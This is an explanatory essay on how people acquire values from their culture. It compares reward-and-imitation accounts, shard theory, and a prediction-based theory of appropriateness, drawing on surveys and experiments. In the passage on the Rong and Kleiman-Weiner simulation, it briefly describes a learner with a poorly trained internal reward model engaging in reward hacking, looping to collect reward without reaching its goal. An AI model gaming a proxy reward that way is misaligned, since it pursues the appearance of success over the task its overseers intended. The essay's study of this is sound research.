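# How people acquire values from their culture, and what decides which values last

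## What a value is and how it can be passed on

People take many of their values from those around them. Children learn what their parents, teachers and friends think about honesty, family, work or religion, adopt some of it, and later pass part of it on to others. Cultural transmission is the passing of beliefs, values and skills from person to person through social learning. Psychologists, anthropologists, economists and evolutionary biologists all study it, often using different words for the same thing. They disagree about how a person comes to hold a value and why some values last for centuries while others disappear.

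A value is something a person treats as worth having or doing for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. For example, a shopper pays in cash in a town she will never visit again, the cashier gives her ten euros too much change, and nobody else notices. She hands the money back. Honesty may well be one of her values, but the act alone doesn't prove it, because she may have acted out of habit or half expected the cashier to count the till and come after her.

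### Ends, means and shared rules

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) uses a model from computer science that helps to tell these cases apart. A person facing a choice imagines a decision tree, whose branches are the actions she could take and the outcomes that might follow. She draws on two kinds of knowledge. The transition function is her knowledge of what leads to what, including her beliefs about means. For example, if she is in the kitchen, opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function contains her values. It gives each outcome a number according to how good or bad she finds it, say 0 for standing in the kitchen and 10 for the chocolate. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her.

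We can put the shopper's choice into the tree with invented numbers. The ten euros are worth 10 to her, and an embarrassing scene at the till counts as −50. If the chance of a scene is one in two, keeping the money is worth 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −15 and returning it is worth 0, so she returns it. If there is no chance of a scene, keeping the money is worth 10, and a shopper for whom honesty was only a means keeps it. But if her reward function also has an entry of −15 for having cheated someone, keeping the money is worth −5 even when nobody could ever find out, so she still returns it. Researchers like to watch people when nobody is checking because secrecy changes what their actions lead to without changing their ends.

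Preferences and policies are easy to confuse with values. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it mixes the two functions. For example, a commuter may prefer the bus to the car only because the bus is cheaper. A policy, in the same models, is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "hand back extra change". Someone can follow that rule for years out of habit without caring about honesty as such, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart from someone who does care.

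Experiments have tested how common it is to stay honest in secret, as the shopper does. In a common design, participants roll a die or flip a coin in private, report the result, and earn more for a better one. *Preferences for truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. The study's website, *Preferences for Truth-telling*, scores reports from −1 for the worst-paid result to +1 for the best-paid, so the average would be 0 if everyone told the truth and 1 if everyone reported whatever paid most. The actual average was 0.234, which means that people passed up about three-quarters of what lying could have earned them. Abeler and colleagues trace this to two main motives, a wish to be honest and a wish to look honest. The second motive makes the results harder to interpret, because even a participant who really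 did roll a six may still worry about what the experimenter will think.

A norm is a group's shared rule about what its members ought or ought not to do, whereas a value belongs to a person. Many people follow norms they don't care about because others expect it or would punish a breach. Internalization is the change by which following a norm becomes an end in itself and no longer depends on sanctions.

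Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tried to separate these motives with an almost pointless rule. Online participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The rule, given in the instructions, was to wait for green, which cost them roughly half of the money. Participants acted alone and anonymously, faced no penalty for jumping the light, and hurt no one by doing so. Even so, 70% waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% waited, so inattention probably explains part of the higher figure.

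Gächter and colleagues say people have intrinsic respect for a rule only if they follow it regardless of what others do or think. By that standard the share is much smaller, about one in four, according to *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025), an account of the study in the student newspaper The Boar. Many of the others who waited seem to have considered what people in general would do or approve of, even while alone at a screen. They were following a norm that they may not have held as a value.

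### Measuring values by survey

Experiments like these deal with one value at a time. To study many values at once, researchers use questionnaires, mostly those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found that his theory was the most commonly used model of values. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. This definition is narrower than the decision-tree sense, which counts even a chocolate bar as a value. It also separates values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Schwartz derives ten basic values from people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and the need of groups to survive.

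| Value | What the person is after | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure | between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by society's standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, and control of people and resources | self-enhancement |
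| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking social rules | conservation |
| Tradition | keeping to inherited customs and religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict, since pursuing one's own success tends to leave less room for helping others. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, and the new items all fitted into the existing ten values. The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience, though. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz,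 Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19 values. One reason was a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the security of society predicted seeing immigration as harmful, while concern for personal security did not.

In Schwartz's older questionnaire, people rate abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) points out that this assumes people have worked out their values and can report them. In the later questionnaires, people read short portraits ("It is important to her to have a good time") and mark how much the person is like them, which assumes only that they can recognise their own values in someone else. The version in the European Social Survey has only 21 portraits, about two per value, and is noisy. Its average reliability, a measure of how well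 the items for one value agree with each other (1 is perfect), is 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the newest version, which has 57 items.

Even if the answers are noisy, they capture something lasting. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, people's scores on the four broader groups of values in one wave correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 with their scores in the next. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) tested the newest version of the questionnaire in 49 cultural groups and found it sound enough to compare how different cultures rank their values.

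It is much less certain that people live by their answers. Correlations between stated values and behaviour are usually weak to moderate. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found them stronger among people who rate the value highly, but that study also relied on self-reported behaviour. People like to appear consistent, so their accounts of what they do match their stated values better than their actual conduct does. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* acknowledges this problem, and *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* therefore treats even the modest published correlations as possible overestimates. People also show some self-flattery about their values. In *On being better than average in values*, those who gave a value high priority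 tended to think it mattered more to them than to others, for nine of the ten values (all but power).

*What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, by Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, checked survey answers against real behaviour. It drew on an experiment in which helpers handed 17,303 "lost" wallets to front-desk staff in 40 countries to see whether the staff would contact the owner. Staff did so more often in countries where more people name tolerance and respect among the qualities that children should learn at home, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation in the answers. Answers about altruism and returning favours, from a different international survey, had no clear relation to how often staff contacted the owner. Each survey question therefore needs to be checked separately, and even one that passes a country-level check like this describes countries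 rather than individuals.

A high survey score also doesn't show whether a person holds a value as an end or as a means, and this limit matters more for the question of where values come from. Milton Rokeach tried to separate the two in his 1970s survey, the starting point for Schwartz's theory, by using two lists. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes the lists as 18 ultimate goals and 18 ways of behaving that serve those goals. Schwartz places his ten values on a single circle, but he remarks in a footnote that benevolence gives people an internalised motive to cooperate, while conformity promotes cooperation as a way of avoiding bad outcomes for oneself. In the decision tree, that second motive looks a lot like a means.

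### Routes and biases

Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, list three ways a value can reach a person. Vertical transmission is from parents to their children, oblique transmission is from other adults, such as teachers, leaders or strangers, and horizontal transmission is between people of the same age group. The route affects which values can spread. A value passed only from parent to child could hardly become common if the people who held it had few children. A teacher or a friend can pass on a value regardless of its effect on family size, and earlier work that Egozi and Ram cite shows that oblique and horizontal transmission can keep harmful traits in circulation.

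People also don't copy at random. A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some people or some ideas more than others. Someone watching a ping-pong match shows success bias if she adopts the grip of the player with more points, because she is judging the grip by the score instead of trying it herself. But someone who copies a rich trader's working habits may also pick up the trader's attitude to lying, whether or not that attitude helped the trader make money.

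Skill is hard to judge from outside, especially for a beginner, so people also look at whom others already follow. This is called prestige bias. In *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, Acerbi (2016) explains that it should work tolerably well in small societies, because respected people there are on average skilled. Acerbi uses George Clooney's coffee advertisements as the standard example of how it can go wrong today, but warns that the evidence on celebrities is mostly anecdotal.

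Conformity has a stricter meaning in this field than in everyday speech. It means being more likely to choose what the majority chooses than if you copied someone at random. If 60 people are eating in one restaurant and 40 in another, a newcomer who follows a random diner's advice has a 60% chance of choosing the fuller one. Only a chance above 60% counts as conformity, because only then does copying increase the majority's share. Similarity also affects whom people copy. Rigoli and Lennon conjecture that a medieval French serf would sooner have imitated other serfs than nobles, who had higher status but seemed a different kind of people.

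Success and prestige sound alike, but they have quite different effects on what spreads. In Egozi and Ram's model, newcomers choose a role model one after another, and the chance that the next newcomer picks person *j* is proportional to

α × (*j*'s apparent success) + (1 − α) × (number of newcomers who have already picked *j*)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on success. If α is the same for everyone, the expected number of followers works out as *j*'s apparent success divided by the average. Prestige drops out. What prestige changes is the scatter around that average: early followers attract more followers, and a few people end up with large followings by luck. Egozi and Ram conclude that success bias plays the role of natural selection, and prestige bias that of genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. Their model does tie success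 to the very trait that people copy. Where success comes from talent or inherited money instead, copying the successful favours no value in particular.

### When selection can act on values

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal spread, but not genes. Cultural selection occurs when some cultural variants spread more than others because people copy or keep them more often, or because the people and groups that hold them last longer.

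People vary a good deal in how they rank Schwartz's ten values. Much of this variation is in the mix of values they hold rather than in which one dominates. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), a paper on language models, cites an estimate that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value.

Inheritance means that learners end up more like the people they learned from than like people in general. For values, this is the condition least certain to hold, because learners can see what someone does but not the reward function behind it. A girl who watches her mother return extra change to a cashier may learn a value (cheating is bad), a belief about means (cashiers notice), or a policy (always hand back the change). Any of these would lead her to return the change in an ordinary shop, but the belief about means would no longer do so if no cashier could notice. A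 behaviour can therefore be passed down unchanged for generations while the reason for it changes.

Unequal spread means that some variants gain holders faster than others because of their own features. Honesty might spread because honest traders attract more customers and therefore more imitators, or because a good story about honesty is easy to remember. Neither would guarantee that honesty is good for the person who adopts it.

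What a learner takes from this copying also depends on how learning works. A learning objective is the quantity that a learner's changes tend to improve, such as the reward she gains or the accuracy of her predictions. A child who adjusts her behaviour to win praise and a child who adjusts her guesses about what adults will say next have different objectives, even if both end up calling lying wrong. Compression means replacing a long description with a shorter one that keeps most of what matters for action. The rule "Don't lie" compresses many cases in which a lie turned out badly.

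Accounts of where values come from disagree on two questions. The first is whether a learner who takes on the values of her culture is getting better at gaining reward and approval or at predicting the people around her. The second is why some values last: because they are useful as short guides to action, because the people and groups that hold them succeed, or because they appeal to minds that already lean their way.

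## The view that values are learned through reward, approval and imitation

On one view, people acquire values by coming to want whatever has regularly gone together with reward. Suppose a girl admits to breaking a vase, and her father hugs her. After enough such hugs, telling the truth feels good in itself. In this account, her learning objective is reward, and her culture matters because other people give most of the hugs and scoldings. The experiments behind the account are ingenious, but most of them concern lights, tones and plastic discs, which are very different from values like honesty.

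### How a neutral thing becomes worth having

Learning from reward has to start with things that are already rewarding. Rigoli and Lennon call these innate incentives, meaning outcomes that people want or avoid without having learned to. Food, water, sex and pain are the obvious examples. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that there are also two less bodily kinds. In every culture researchers have studied, very young children seek closeness to adults and cooperate with them unprompted. They also seek out new and surprising things when they gain nothing else by it.

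People have to learn the rest of the reward function. One way is conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral thing that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding too. For example, a rat that has often seen a light come on before food will later press a lever that turns on the light. That alone is weak evidence that the rat values the light itself, because it may be pressing the lever in the hope of food.

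Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, separated the two possibilities by putting rats off the reward. The rats first learned to associate a visual cue with sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. If they had wanted the cue only for the sake of the sugar, they should have ignored the lever, but they pressed it again and again because they had come to want the cue for itself.

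A standard rule for this kind of learning comes from the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current value of the cue, r is the reward that follows it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what the cue had led it to expect. Suppose the reward is worth 10, α is 0.5 and the cue starts at 0. After one pairing the cue is worth 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. After two it is worth 7.5, after three 8.75, and it gets closer to 10 with each further pairing.

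The rule also explains why the rats kept pressing. It keeps one number for the cue and no record of what the reward was. The cue was absent when the sugar was made sickening, so its number didn't change. But some of what animals learn does depend on the reward's current value. In other experiments, Rescorla taught animals that one cue signaled food and that a tone signaled the cue, and then made the food worthless. The animals stopped reacting to the first cue but still reacted to the tone, which had never come with food. Rigoli concludes that animals treat a cue close to the reward partly as an end and partly as a means, while the value of a more distant cue no longer depends on the reward. This would help to explain human values, many of which are several steps removed from food or warmth. But Rescorla measured automatic reactions, and nobody has yet checked whether animals would work for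 the tone after the food has lost its value.

Rigoli argues that evolution built animals that chase signs of food they no longer want because planning takes a lot of time and effort. A chess player can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so she aims for something nearer, such as winning a piece. Similarly, a shopper who had to trace every coin to the meals it might buy would never finish shopping. It is much easier to treat money as good in itself, but someone who does so may go on wanting money even where it buys nothing.

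### Learning from what happens to others

Children also learn by watching others, but much of what they learn this way is how to get things they already value. In an experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues, children watched a film of someone attacking a doll. Those who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no film, and those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. Rigoli points out that the children may have learned only that hitting the doll brings a reward, without acquiring any new value. That would change the transition function but not the reward function.

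A few experiments come closer to showing that people have learned a new value. In one from 1976, preschoolers watched other children perform an action, see a visual cue and then get a reward. The watchers later worked for the cue themselves, even though no reward followed. Rigoli and Lennon call this vicarious conditioned reinforcement and suggest that stories work in the same way. A child can learn from *Little Red Riding Hood* what happens to gullible people without experiencing it. But nobody has run the equivalent of the sugar-water test, which would make the reward worthless and then check whether the watchers still want the cue. Rigoli therefore regards the vicarious case as unproven.

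The other route is imitative incentive learning, in which a person works out what someone else wants and comes to want it too, without needing any reward. The best evidence is an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged 3 to 5. At first, getting a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task made no difference to how well the children did. They then watched other children receive discs while working, but couldn't see what the others were doing. When they earned discs again, on another task, their performance improved. The children had never seen a disc lead to anything else they wanted, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the discs for their own sake. But they may have taken a disc as a sign that they were doing well, which would make it a substitute for approval.

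A related experiment, *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, tested whether the other child's presence matters. Its three preschoolers initially had no interest in bits of string or toothpicks. The experimenters put these objects in a cup beside each child and didn't let the child have any. In one version the cup stood in front of an empty chair, and in the other a second child sat there. The objects became attractive only when the second child was present. Being refused something was apparently not enough to make it attractive, though three children are a small basis for any general claim.

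In most other studies it is hard to tell imitation from approval. In one, participants chose between small rewards soon and larger rewards later, first for themselves and then for a partner, whose preferences they learned from feedback after every choice. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. They may have imitated the partner, but they could also see from the feedback whether they had pleased someone, so approval may have caused the change. In another study, without such feedback, people came to favour symbols they had seen someone else choose. But those symbols paid out money, so the participants may only have concluded that the other person knew which ones paid best.

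### Approval as a teacher

Rigoli and Lennon combine these kinds of learning in what they call the cultural incentive learning framework. The structure of a society, including its laws, economy and technology, determines which things regularly come before reward or punishment. Other people add their own experiences to watch and their own aims to copy. The values that result guide people's choices, which in turn change the society. For example, a medieval French serf lived under a lord who took part of his harvest and ran the local court. The serf suffered for defying the lord, saw his neighbours suffer for it, and saw most of them obey. In the framework, all of this would teach him to value obedience for its own sake. (Rigoli and Lennon also derive a theory of historical change from this, in which new rewards push values to change and imitation slows them down.)

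Rigoli and Lennon's framework differs from an older idea in the study of cultural evolution, in which people pursue intermediate goals because they believe these lead to food or some other innate reward. In the older theory, an archer practises her aim in order to eat. In Rigoli and Lennon's framework, she may come to care about good aim itself, and would then keep practising even when she had plenty of food. They also admit that for most copying, nobody knows whether people come to value the thing they copy or only want what it brings them. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like it, or may only want the admiration it attracts.

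Approval is an especially convenient reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, compares it with learning from the natural results of one's actions. A child who learns that a mushroom is poisonous by eating it may die, whereas a scolding only makes the child cry. Natural results can also come too late to be much use. When a crop fails, the farmer can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil, the weather or her own technique was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can frown as soon as she plants a seed too deep.

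A neighbour's disapproval helps a learner only if the neighbour wants her to succeed, since it could also be used to mislead a rival. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* replies that interests were often close enough in early human groups. Parents gain nothing by teaching their children badly. When a group hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much meat, and a child who learns to share saves the others the trouble of driving out a cheat later. This is plausible for parents and hunting partners, but a lord's interests were much further from his serfs', and his punishments could teach them obedience whether or not it did them any good.

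A value like honesty or respect for tradition is also far more abstract than a cue such as a light or a disc, which an animal or a child can see. Rigoli offers a guess about how people might learn such values through reward. Someone wins approval for going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents, and comes to like doing each of them. Her brain then identifies what the three have in common, respect for tradition, and she begins to value that in new situations too. No experiment has tested this, so for the kind of values that Schwartz's surveys measure, the reward account is still an extrapolation from simpler cases.

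### When nobody is there to approve

If approval teaches a child to be honest, it is unclear why she stays honest after she leaves home. Under the update rule, once a cue stops bringing a reward (r = 0), its value falls from 8.75 to 4.4, then to 2.2, and soon to almost nothing. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies this problem with a computer simulation.

The learner is a program that moves around a five-by-five grid. One square is green, three hold obstacles, and the layout changes at random. The learner can turn or step forward, and has 20 moves in each round. Every step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. The green square gives no reward of its own, but a simulated caregiver gives the learner 0.4 for reaching it. If the square is five steps away, the total reward for the trip is 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 while the caregiver is present and −0.225 once the caregiver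 has gone.

An ordinary reward learner gets steadily better at reaching the green square while the caregiver stays. When the caregiver leaves after 6,000 rounds, the learner keeps adjusting to its rewards, which are now all negative, and soon stops going to the square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second part, an internal model of social reward. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores each situation, what it did and how much reward the caregiver gave. A neural network learns from these records to predict the caregiver's reward for any action in any situation. Most actions earn nothing, so the training uses a balanced mix of rewarded and unrewarded ones. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions take the place of the missing rewards:

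U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

U is the total reward, R_e the penalty for moving, R_s the reward from the caregiver and R_i the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. After the caregiver left, a learner with the internal reward kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The learner's own reward function now included something that only the caregiver had valued before.

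The internal model also helped the learner in places that the caregiver had never seen. In another test, the learner practised with a single obstacle and then faced grids with five, without a caregiver. It only partly succeeded if learning stopped when the caregiver left. If it kept learning from its internal rewards, it did significantly better, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a learner that still had a caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this is because the internal model has the easier task. It only has to recognise which single move deserves a reward, whereas finding the way to the square takes a sequence of correct moves. A grown-up child might likewise recognise a dishonest act in a job her parents knew nothing about, and still have to work out how to do the job honestly.

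But the learner can internalize the wrong thing. When its network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less and less often. In one case it went round in loops that its faulty model scored highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. More experience with the caregiver made such errors less likely, since each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's prediction error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner draw from this the rule that a child is ready to leave home when the burden of getting a little more feedback would outweigh the improvement in her internal model.

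The simulation can also produce something like kindness. In a version with two characters, a boulder blocked the other character's way, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that character reached its goal. The learner worked out that it had to move the boulder. After the caregiver left, a learner with an internal model kept helping in new layouts, while one without it stopped. The timing of the reward matters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real parent would probably praise the child when she moves the boulder, and a simple learner would then conclude that moving boulders is the point. A child has to work out whether her parents approve of an action for its own sake or for its results.

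The simulation shows that an internal model of approval would be enough to preserve a value, but not that children have one. The result also depends on the internal model learning only while the caregiver is present, so that it never receives a reward of zero after the caregiver leaves. If every unpraised trip to the green square counted as evidence that the caregiver no longer cared, the model would unlearn the value too. Someone who has moved away from home can tell that her mother's silence isn't indifference. The simulation doesn't cover what happens when she moves in with people who plainly don't care about honesty and gets real evidence that it goes unrewarded there.

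### Many small values

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also builds values out of rewards, but divides values up differently. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and finds her friend's smile rewarding. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to see the friend or to tell the joke. After many such events she has a "friendship-shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby and pushes her towards spending time together.

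In shard theory, a person has many shards, each of which grew out of particular rewards in particular situations. When several are active at once, they push her toward different plans, and what she does depends on how strong each one is. An accountant might be scrupulous with her clients' money but cheat at cards with her brother. She may have a strong honesty shard for client accounts, where honesty has always brought her trust, and a weak one for card games, where her family laughed at her tricks. Her behavior would need further explanation if honesty were a single number in her reward function.

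The theory has more trouble explaining values that apply in every situation, as Schwartz's ten are meant to. Shards can spread to similar situations, but the theory has to explain how someone who learned to be honest with clients comes to be honest with strangers too. Rigoli's guess about how the brain arrives at respect for tradition could be one explanation. Critics also object that genetic differences between people correlate with differences in their attitudes, which a theory built on reward events has to account for. The essay *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, the effects of a person's beliefs on her values.

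### Where reward starts and why costly values last

An account that explains values by reward must explain what makes the first rewards rewarding. Innate incentives adequately explain food and pain. Approval is the harder case, since so much of the account depends on it. It may be innately rewarding too, because people in small groups who cared about their reputation would have found partners for hunting and raising children more easily. Or babies may learn to value it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* points out that a happy caregiver tends to bring food, warmth and touch, while an angry one brings loud and unpleasant noise. A baby could learn to like signs of a happy parent just as the rats learned to like their cue. Both answers trace the value of approval back to something innate, but the second requires fewer special instincts. It also makes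 the risky prediction that a baby whose caregivers smiled at random would grow up caring little about smiles.

The simple update rule doesn't easily explain why people keep values that make them lose money or friends, or suffer worse. Suppose that honesty is worth 8.75 to someone, and that each honest act now brings her a net loss of 2. With α = 0.5, the value of honesty falls to 3.4, then 0.7, then −0.7, so after three honest acts she would rather avoid honesty. But according to research that Rigoli cites, people mostly acquire their ethical values while growing up and largely keep them as adults.

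One reply is that a value may still be present after it has stopped guiding behaviour. Animals that no longer react to a cue in one cage often react to it again in another, and old fears can return long after the danger has passed. It is not yet known whether values that people have learned as ends return in the same way. Another reply is that acting on a value can bring internal rewards as well as hardship. The simulated learner keeps moving towards a square that brings no external reward, despite a penalty of 0.045 per step, because its internal reward is larger than the penalty. Imitation could also sustain a value after its rewards have ended, and Rigoli and Lennon use this to explain rituals and taboos with no obvious function. They add that imitation works best when the custom isn't too demanding, so it does little to explain martyrdom. Evolutionary models of internalization address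 a different question, which is why people would have evolved the capacity for values that require sacrifice.

These replies are reasonable, but each adds a reward or a memory that an observer can't see, and with enough of those the account could explain any behaviour. A human version of the sugar-water experiment would be a better test. If a boy learned to value hard work from a teacher he admired, and later despised the teacher, the account implies that he might still value hard work. If he stopped valuing it at once, he had only ever valued it as a means to the teacher's approval.

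The most damaging evidence against this view is how quickly values can be learned. The philosopher Carruthers argues in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition* that children internalize norms too quickly and reliably for conditioning to be the cause. In one study, children who were told only that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" changed their attitudes to these invented groups, on a test that didn't ask for their opinion directly. Repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things had no such effect. In another study, a single short story about an unfamiliar group gave people an attitude that survived many rounds of conditioning in the opposite direction.

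Rigoli doubts that instruction is a separate way of learning values. Someone who does as she is told may only want approval, and if she comes to want the thing itself, that may be because she associates it with approval or copies the speaker's wishes. This is a reasonable explanation for instructions to pursue a goal, since nobody has shown that people come to want the instructed goal for its own sake. It explains the experiment with invented groups less well, because telling children about a group in a sentence affected how much they liked it, while pairing had not. But that experiment only measured whether children liked groups such as the Squarefaces, which doesn't show that instruction can make people follow a norm when it is against their interests and nobody is watching.

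Carruthers still gives reward a role. He proposes that a child who comes to believe that something is forbidden immediately feels that it is bad, and that other people's approval and disapproval then strengthen the feeling. On this account, the girl would already have learned from what people say that lying is wrong before her father hugged her, and the hug would help her keep that value.

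## The view that values come from learning to predict one's culture

On a rival view of how people acquire values, a girl's learning objective is accurate prediction. She listens to thousands of conversations, watches what people do, and gets better at guessing what comes next. Eventually she can also guess what someone like her would do, and she acts on that guess. If she can learn from what people say that lying is wrong, she may not need the hug. Praise and scolding still matter because they show her what people approve of, but she can learn the same thing from hearing someone else scolded.

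Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give the most detailed version of this view in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They model a person on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word. They assume that the human brain contains a network that does a similar job, and they cite studies in which the internal activity of language models matched the brain activity of people listening to speech. The models that were best at predicting the next word matched it best. These studies are good evidence that the brain predicts language, but they don't show that prediction determines what people do.

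### Acting by completing a pattern

In this theory, a person facing a choice answers three questions, which Leibo and colleagues take from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does someone like me do in a situation like this? Her answer to the third question is the action she takes. She needn't ask the questions in words, since they are only a way of describing how her brain combines information.

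The formal model has three parts: a memory M, a workspace z that holds whatever is on her mind, and a network p that gives a probability to every possible continuation of a string of words. A new observation o enters the workspace and brings up the most similar memories. The network then answers a series of questions, and each answer (z₁, z₂ and so on) joins the workspace and influences the next. Finally the network predicts her action:

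a ~ p( · | o, z₁, …, z_K)

The formula means that the action a is drawn from the network's probabilities, given everything in the workspace. She carries it out, and the whole episode goes into memory.

For example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her workspace also contains "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", so the most likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, but she would recall it whenever she saw an apple, while Bob's request applies only to this one. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network already contains that kind of common sense.

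Alice can therefore learn in two ways. A new memory can change her behaviour at once. Memories she uses again and again gradually become part of the network, and then guide her even when she doesn't recall them. Leibo and colleagues use this to separate explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a stranger, which people follow without being able to state the rule. They think repetition changes implicit norms but argument has little effect on them.

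*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier and longer version of the theory, explains tastes in the same way. Suppose someone asks herself what kind of person she is, and recalls many times when she happily listened to Mongolian folk music and few when she happily listened to dance music. She concludes that she likes folk music, and chooses it the next time. Her taste comes from what she has been doing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar point about morals when he wrote that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

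On this view, a person has no reward function, in terms of the decision tree. Her apparent values are descriptions of herself, or goals that suit her role, that make some actions more likely than others. Honesty might be the thought "I'm an honest person", or her network might have learned it so well that she acts honestly without the thought. The second case is hard to tell from a habit, and the theory doesn't clearly distinguish them.

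### Five facts about norms

Leibo and colleagues set out to explain five facts about norms, one of which is that norms depend on context. For example, people may shout outdoors but not in a cinema, and a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not. The theory explains this easily, because the place and the person's role are both in the workspace when she acts.

Norms are also largely arbitrary. Nothing about funerals requires black clothes, for example. The theory explains this by precedent. The more of a person's memories of black clothes at funerals we could replace with memories of white ones, the more likely she would be to wear white. A single mourner in white adds only one memory to everyone else's many memories of black, so the custom persists whether or not it is useful.

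People mostly follow norms automatically, even when tired or busy with something else. According to the theory, lowering one's voice indoors is a short and very probable continuation. Deliberation is a longer chain of continuations, and a second task such as remembering a list of digits interrupts it.

Some norms nevertheless change fast. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of it. Each person who switches gives the others a new precedent, which makes the next switch more likely.

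The last fact is that people maintain norms by approving and disapproving, and here the theory differs most from the reward account. In this theory, a sanction is information that changes which action is more likely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a dinner guest has a 70% chance of starting to eat before the host sits down. If she sees the host frown at another guest who has started, her chance falls to 20%, even though nobody has punished her. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave.

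The theory explains these five facts well, but they are facts about norms, and people follow many norms that they don't hold as values. Leibo and colleagues also chose the list themselves. A defender of the reward account might have added that people change their behaviour when incentives change, or that they keep wanting sweets even if their culture disapproves of them.

### Whether the theory is simpler without reward

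Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives work, but they argue that their theory can explain the same behaviour more simply. If a manager has the thought "the goal is to maximise quarterly profits" in her workspace, a network that has learned from enough business talk will continue with something profitable. Weighing costs and benefits is then another norm that economists and managers learn and enforce on each other. A rational-choice theory needs a mechanism that maximises reward and a researcher to say what the rewards are. Their theory needs only pattern completion, so they prefer it by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the explanation with fewer assumptions.

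This count of assumptions is misleading, because the network has to contain everything that a reward theory would put into the reward function, and much more, before it can predict what a manager or a mourner will do. The theory is short to state because it leaves all of this to the network. And if the network can imitate any reward-seeker, no choice that a reward theory explains could count as evidence against the prediction theory. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* grants that both kinds of theory are general enough to fit all the facts.

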